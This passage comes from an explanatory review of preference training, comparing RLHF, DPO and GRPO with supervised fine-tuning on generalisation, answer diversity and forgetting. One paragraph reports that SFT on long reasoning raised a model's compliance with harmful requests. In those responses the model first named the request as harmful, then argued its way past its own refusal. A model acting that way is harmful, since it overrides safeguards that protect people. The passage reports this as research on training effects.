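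If this explanation is right, the gap should close when judging is as hard as writing. The researchers tried two such tasks. In the first, writing two-word summaries, online training raised the win rate by about one point at most. The second used ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with the human reference, as the true reward. A judge would have to know the reference to predict this score, and anyone who knew it could write it out. Online training didn't help on this task either.

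Both results fit the explanation, but each could also be explained another way. There are few sensible two-word summaries of a post, so the stored pairs may already cover them. With ROUGE-L, the learned reward model was probably poor, and no method that relies on a poor reward model should do well. Better evidence is that a reward model much smaller than the policy selected summaries about as well as one of equal size, and a much larger one was no better. Judging Reddit summaries does seem easy. The researchers claim only that they found less evidence against this explanation than against the others.

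### Where the good answers are

The value of new samples also depends on how often the starting model already writes good answers. Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, using artificial rewards for length so that they knew the true quality of every answer. They varied how old the samples were when PPO trained on them. Separately, they used stored pairs to compare DPO with SFT on the chosen answers.

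| The best answers | Effect of fresher samples in PPO | DPO against SFT on chosen answers |
|---|---|---|
| Short, which the starting model rarely writes | Better results | DPO much better |
| Of average length, which it often writes | Little difference | About equal |
| Short, with stored pairs unlike the model's own answers | Better results, with wider gaps during training | DPO much better |

The formula for ideal SFT on chosen answers helps explain the first two rows. When the model wrote the pairs, one round can at most double an answer's probability. For example, one round raises the best answer's probability from 40% to 64%, or from 0.1% to 0.2%. An answer that starts at 0.1% would need about ten rounds with new samples to become common.

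In the last column of the table, DPO also beat SFT when trained on the same stored text, so a method can beat SFT without any new samples. New samples and rejected answers each helped on their own, and DPO on freshly sampled pairs did best on both tasks that favoured short answers. With more realistic preference data, Tajwar and colleagues again found that offline DPO improved on the starting model much more than SFT on the chosen answers did, for both Pythia-1.4B and Mistral-7B. A reward model judged those results, so we don't know how large the difference would look to people.

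Fresh samples also change the objective of likelihood training. Tajwar and colleagues prove that on fresh, reward-weighted samples it minimises a form of the reverse KL divergence, as RLHF does, instead of the forward KL. Repeated SFT on filtered samples therefore belongs with the on-policy methods, even though each update uses the ordinary SFT loss. The samples don't have to be completely fresh. In the test with short answers, two updates on each batch of best-of-N samples worked better than one, though many more did harm.

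### Less varied answers

Reverse KL favours a few good answers over broad coverage, so we would expect RLHF to reduce variety. In 2023, Robert Kirk and colleagues compared SFT, best-of-N and RLHF, and found that RLHF generalised better than SFT to prompts unlike those in training but gave less varied answers.

The objective causes some of this loss. In the earlier example, a starting model writes four summaries equally often, and labellers always rank them in the same order.

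| Policy | Share of the best summary | Chance that two samples are the same |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 25% | 25% |
| Ideal SFT on chosen answers | 44% | 33% |
| Maximum win rate with a KL penalty, $\beta = 0.1$ | 92% | 85% |

In this example the lost variety consists of worse summaries, so most users wouldn't miss it. If two summaries had equal rewards, the optimal policy would keep them in their original proportions. But real training can lose good variety too. Tajwar and colleagues show, for a general class of losses with rejected answers, that when the loss lowers the probability of a rejected answer, much of the freed probability goes to the answer that is already most likely. A less common answer of the same quality gains little and may even become less likely.

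To measure how much RLHF reduces the variety of answers, researchers should compare the RLHF model with an SFT model at its best temperature, since lowering the temperature also makes answers less varied.

### Forgetting

On-policy training may also affect how much a model forgets. The main evidence comes from tasks where a program checks the answer, so it doesn't directly concern human preferences. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and software tool use, with either SFT or GRPO. GRPO is a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares each answer's reward with those of other answers to the same prompt. The reward was 1 for success and 0 for failure, without a KL penalty.

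The researchers trained dozens of models with different settings and compared SFT and GRPO at equal performance on the new task. The GRPO models kept nearly all their earlier performance on six unrelated tests, including tests of general knowledge, programming and instruction following. The SFT models improved on the new task only by losing much of that earlier performance. In mathematics, even a small gain from SFT came with a sharp loss on the unrelated tests. The researchers found the same pattern in a robot control model that learned to pick up a can.

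Their explanation is that many different policies can solve a task, and on-policy training tends to find one close to the starting model. In a small image task that illustrates this, a network sees a handwritten digit and must answer with any digit of the same parity. Suppose it sees a 4 and initially answers "4" with probability 50%, "9" with 29%, "8" with 20% and "0" with 1%. Reinforcement learning rewards all the even answers. If it scales up their probabilities in proportion, the new policy is always right and only 0.34 nats from the old one. SFT trains on a particular label, and if that label is "0", the network has to move 4.6 nats to be always right.

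(These figures put the new policy first in the KL divergence. Shenfeld and colleagues put the starting model first, which gives an infinite value once the new policy rules out an answer that the starting model could give.)

In experiments with this image task, a quadratic function of the KL divergence on the new task explained 96% of the variation in forgetting on a second task, recognising clothes, across both training methods. For the language models, it explained 71%.

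In the experiment most useful for a comparison with SFT, Shenfeld and colleagues changed only the labels. They calculated which correct labels would move the image network least and trained on those. This version of SFT forgot less than reinforcement learning did. In another test, SFT on the outputs of a model trained by reinforcement learning matched that model's balance between learning and forgetting. The forgetting therefore came from demonstrations far from what the model would have written, not from the likelihood loss. Learning from rejected answers didn't explain the difference either, since an on-policy method that learns only from successes also stayed close to the starting model.

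*Retaining by Doing* (2025) supports part of this, since SFT on answers produced by GRPO again led to less forgetting. But across its models, methods and datasets, the correlation between KL divergence and forgetting was only 0.52, so a straight-line fit would explain about 27% of the variation in forgetting. The paper estimated the divergence from 100 examples, so noise may have weakened the correlation, but the link is less reliable than the image task suggests.

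The advantage of on-policy training may be smaller with human preferences than with a success check. Once every sample passes a success check, all rewards are equal and GRPO gets no further signal from them. The nearest policy that always succeeds is 0.69 nats from a starting model that succeeds half of the time, and 4.6 nats from one that succeeds once in 100 attempts. With a reward model, some other answer can nearly always score higher, so training keeps moving the policy until the KL penalty or the developer stops it. OpenAI's larger RLHF summariser ended up 14 nats from its SFT model.

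On-policy sampling alone didn't prevent forgetting in the InstructGPT project, where RLHF on human preferences caused it and the researchers had to add pretraining text to limit it. The finding about labels probably carries over better, because it concerns the text that SFT imitates and not the source of the reward. A developer worried about forgetting can use demonstrations close to the model's own writing style.

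### Does SFT only memorise?

In 2025, Tianzhe Chu and colleagues reported that, on synthetic tasks with checkable answers, SFT memorises its training data while reinforcement learning generalises to new versions of a task. Other researchers then found that SFT on mathematics improved a model's mathematics but did little for other subjects.

In 2026, Ren and colleagues investigated when this is true. They fine-tuned pretrained models on 20,480 mathematics problems with long worked solutions generated by Qwen3-32B, keeping only solutions with correct answers. They then tested the models on mathematics and on subjects absent from the training data.

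After one pass through the data, Qwen3-14B-Base had improved greatly at mathematics, but its score for following exact instructions had fallen from 64.2% to 54.3%, the same weakness the earlier studies found. With a fifth of the learning rate, that score fell to 40.5%. The researchers then trained for eight passes and tested the model along the way. The table shows averages over three runs, with 80 updates per pass.

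| Test | Before training | 20 updates | 80 updates | 640 updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (MATH500) | 77.8% | 68.2% | 90.6% | 95.3% |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 37.5% | 15.5% | 42.0% | 54.5% |
| Science (GPQA-Diamond) | 41.8% | 29.3% | 46.1% | 63.4% |
| Broad knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 61.8% | 40.8% | 71.5% | 74.2% |
| Exact instructions (IFEval) | 64.2% | 35.6% | 58.2% | 68.4% |

Every score fell at first and then rose above its starting value. Researchers who stopped early could therefore have mistaken too little training for an inability to generalise.

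The kind of demonstration also mattered. One experiment trained Qwen3-14B-Base on solutions to Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The solutions contain a lot of trial, error and checking but hardly any mathematical knowledge. Training on them raised the model's score from 14.7% to 41.7% on the AIME competition and from 37.5% to 43.8% on programming. Merely memorising the demonstrations would not have improved either score.

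Small models gained much less. After the same training on mathematics, the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model scored slightly lower than before on MATH500, AIME and programming, although it improved from 22.0% to 33.7% on MMLU-Pro. It also kept writing very long answers, averaging 28,900 tokens on the programming test. This was close to the limit of 32,768, so many answers were probably cut off.

Instruction following did not always recover fully, even in capable models. Granite-4.1-8B-Base's programming score rose from 7.8% to 43.8%, but its IFEval score fell from 55.2% to 26.5% in the first 20 updates and had recovered only to 42.3% after eight passes.

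Training on long solutions also made the models less safe. Before training, Qwen3-14B-Base fully complied with 20.0% of a set of harmful requests. Afterwards it complied with 53.7%, compared with 23.3% for a model trained on the same solutions without the long reasoning. Its responses often began by stating that a request was harmful, then gave a justification for complying, such as an educational purpose. Ren and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to keep looking for ways around obstacles, including its own refusals. If they are right, this is also a form of generalisation, but an unwanted one.

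They also ran GRPO on the same problems, with the same starting model, batch size and number of updates.

| Test | Before training | SFT | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 77.8% | 95.1% | 86.6% |
| AIME 2024 | 14.7% | 66.0% | 19.7% |
| LiveCodeBench | 37.5% | 55.1% | 44.0% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 41.8% | 63.3% | 51.2% |
| IFEval | 64.2% | 68.9% | 65.9% |

(The SFT figures come from a single run. A second version of GRPO, with a different reward for the format of the answer, scored slightly lower on all of these tests except IFEval, where it reached 69.7%.)

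SFT did better on every reasoning test, but this doesn't make it the better method in general. The SFT model learned from a larger model's solutions, while the GRPO model had only its own attempts and a check of the final answer. The two runs also used different amounts of computation, and GRPO depends heavily on reward design. The comparison shows that a good enough source of demonstrations can outweigh the benefit of on-policy training. Both methods improved performance in programming and science after training on mathematics alone.

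These results weaken the claim that SFT inherently fails to generalise. They are less informative about forgetting, because Ren and colleagues measured what pretrained models gained from training. Shenfeld and colleagues measured how much a model that could already follow instructions lost. That model lost a lot, but it had 3 billion parameters, a size at which SFT may also generalise poorly, so the forgetting experiment would be worth repeating on a larger model.

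No experiment here tests whether SFT on ordinary conversations goes through the same fall and recovery. Short answers are easier to fit than 16,000 tokens of reasoning, so the fall may be smaller or absent. But several well-known SFT baselines for preference training, including those for Reddit posts and books, were trained for only one pass through their data. Before concluding that preference training generalises better than SFT, researchers should check that the SFT model's scores on unfamiliar prompts have stopped rising.
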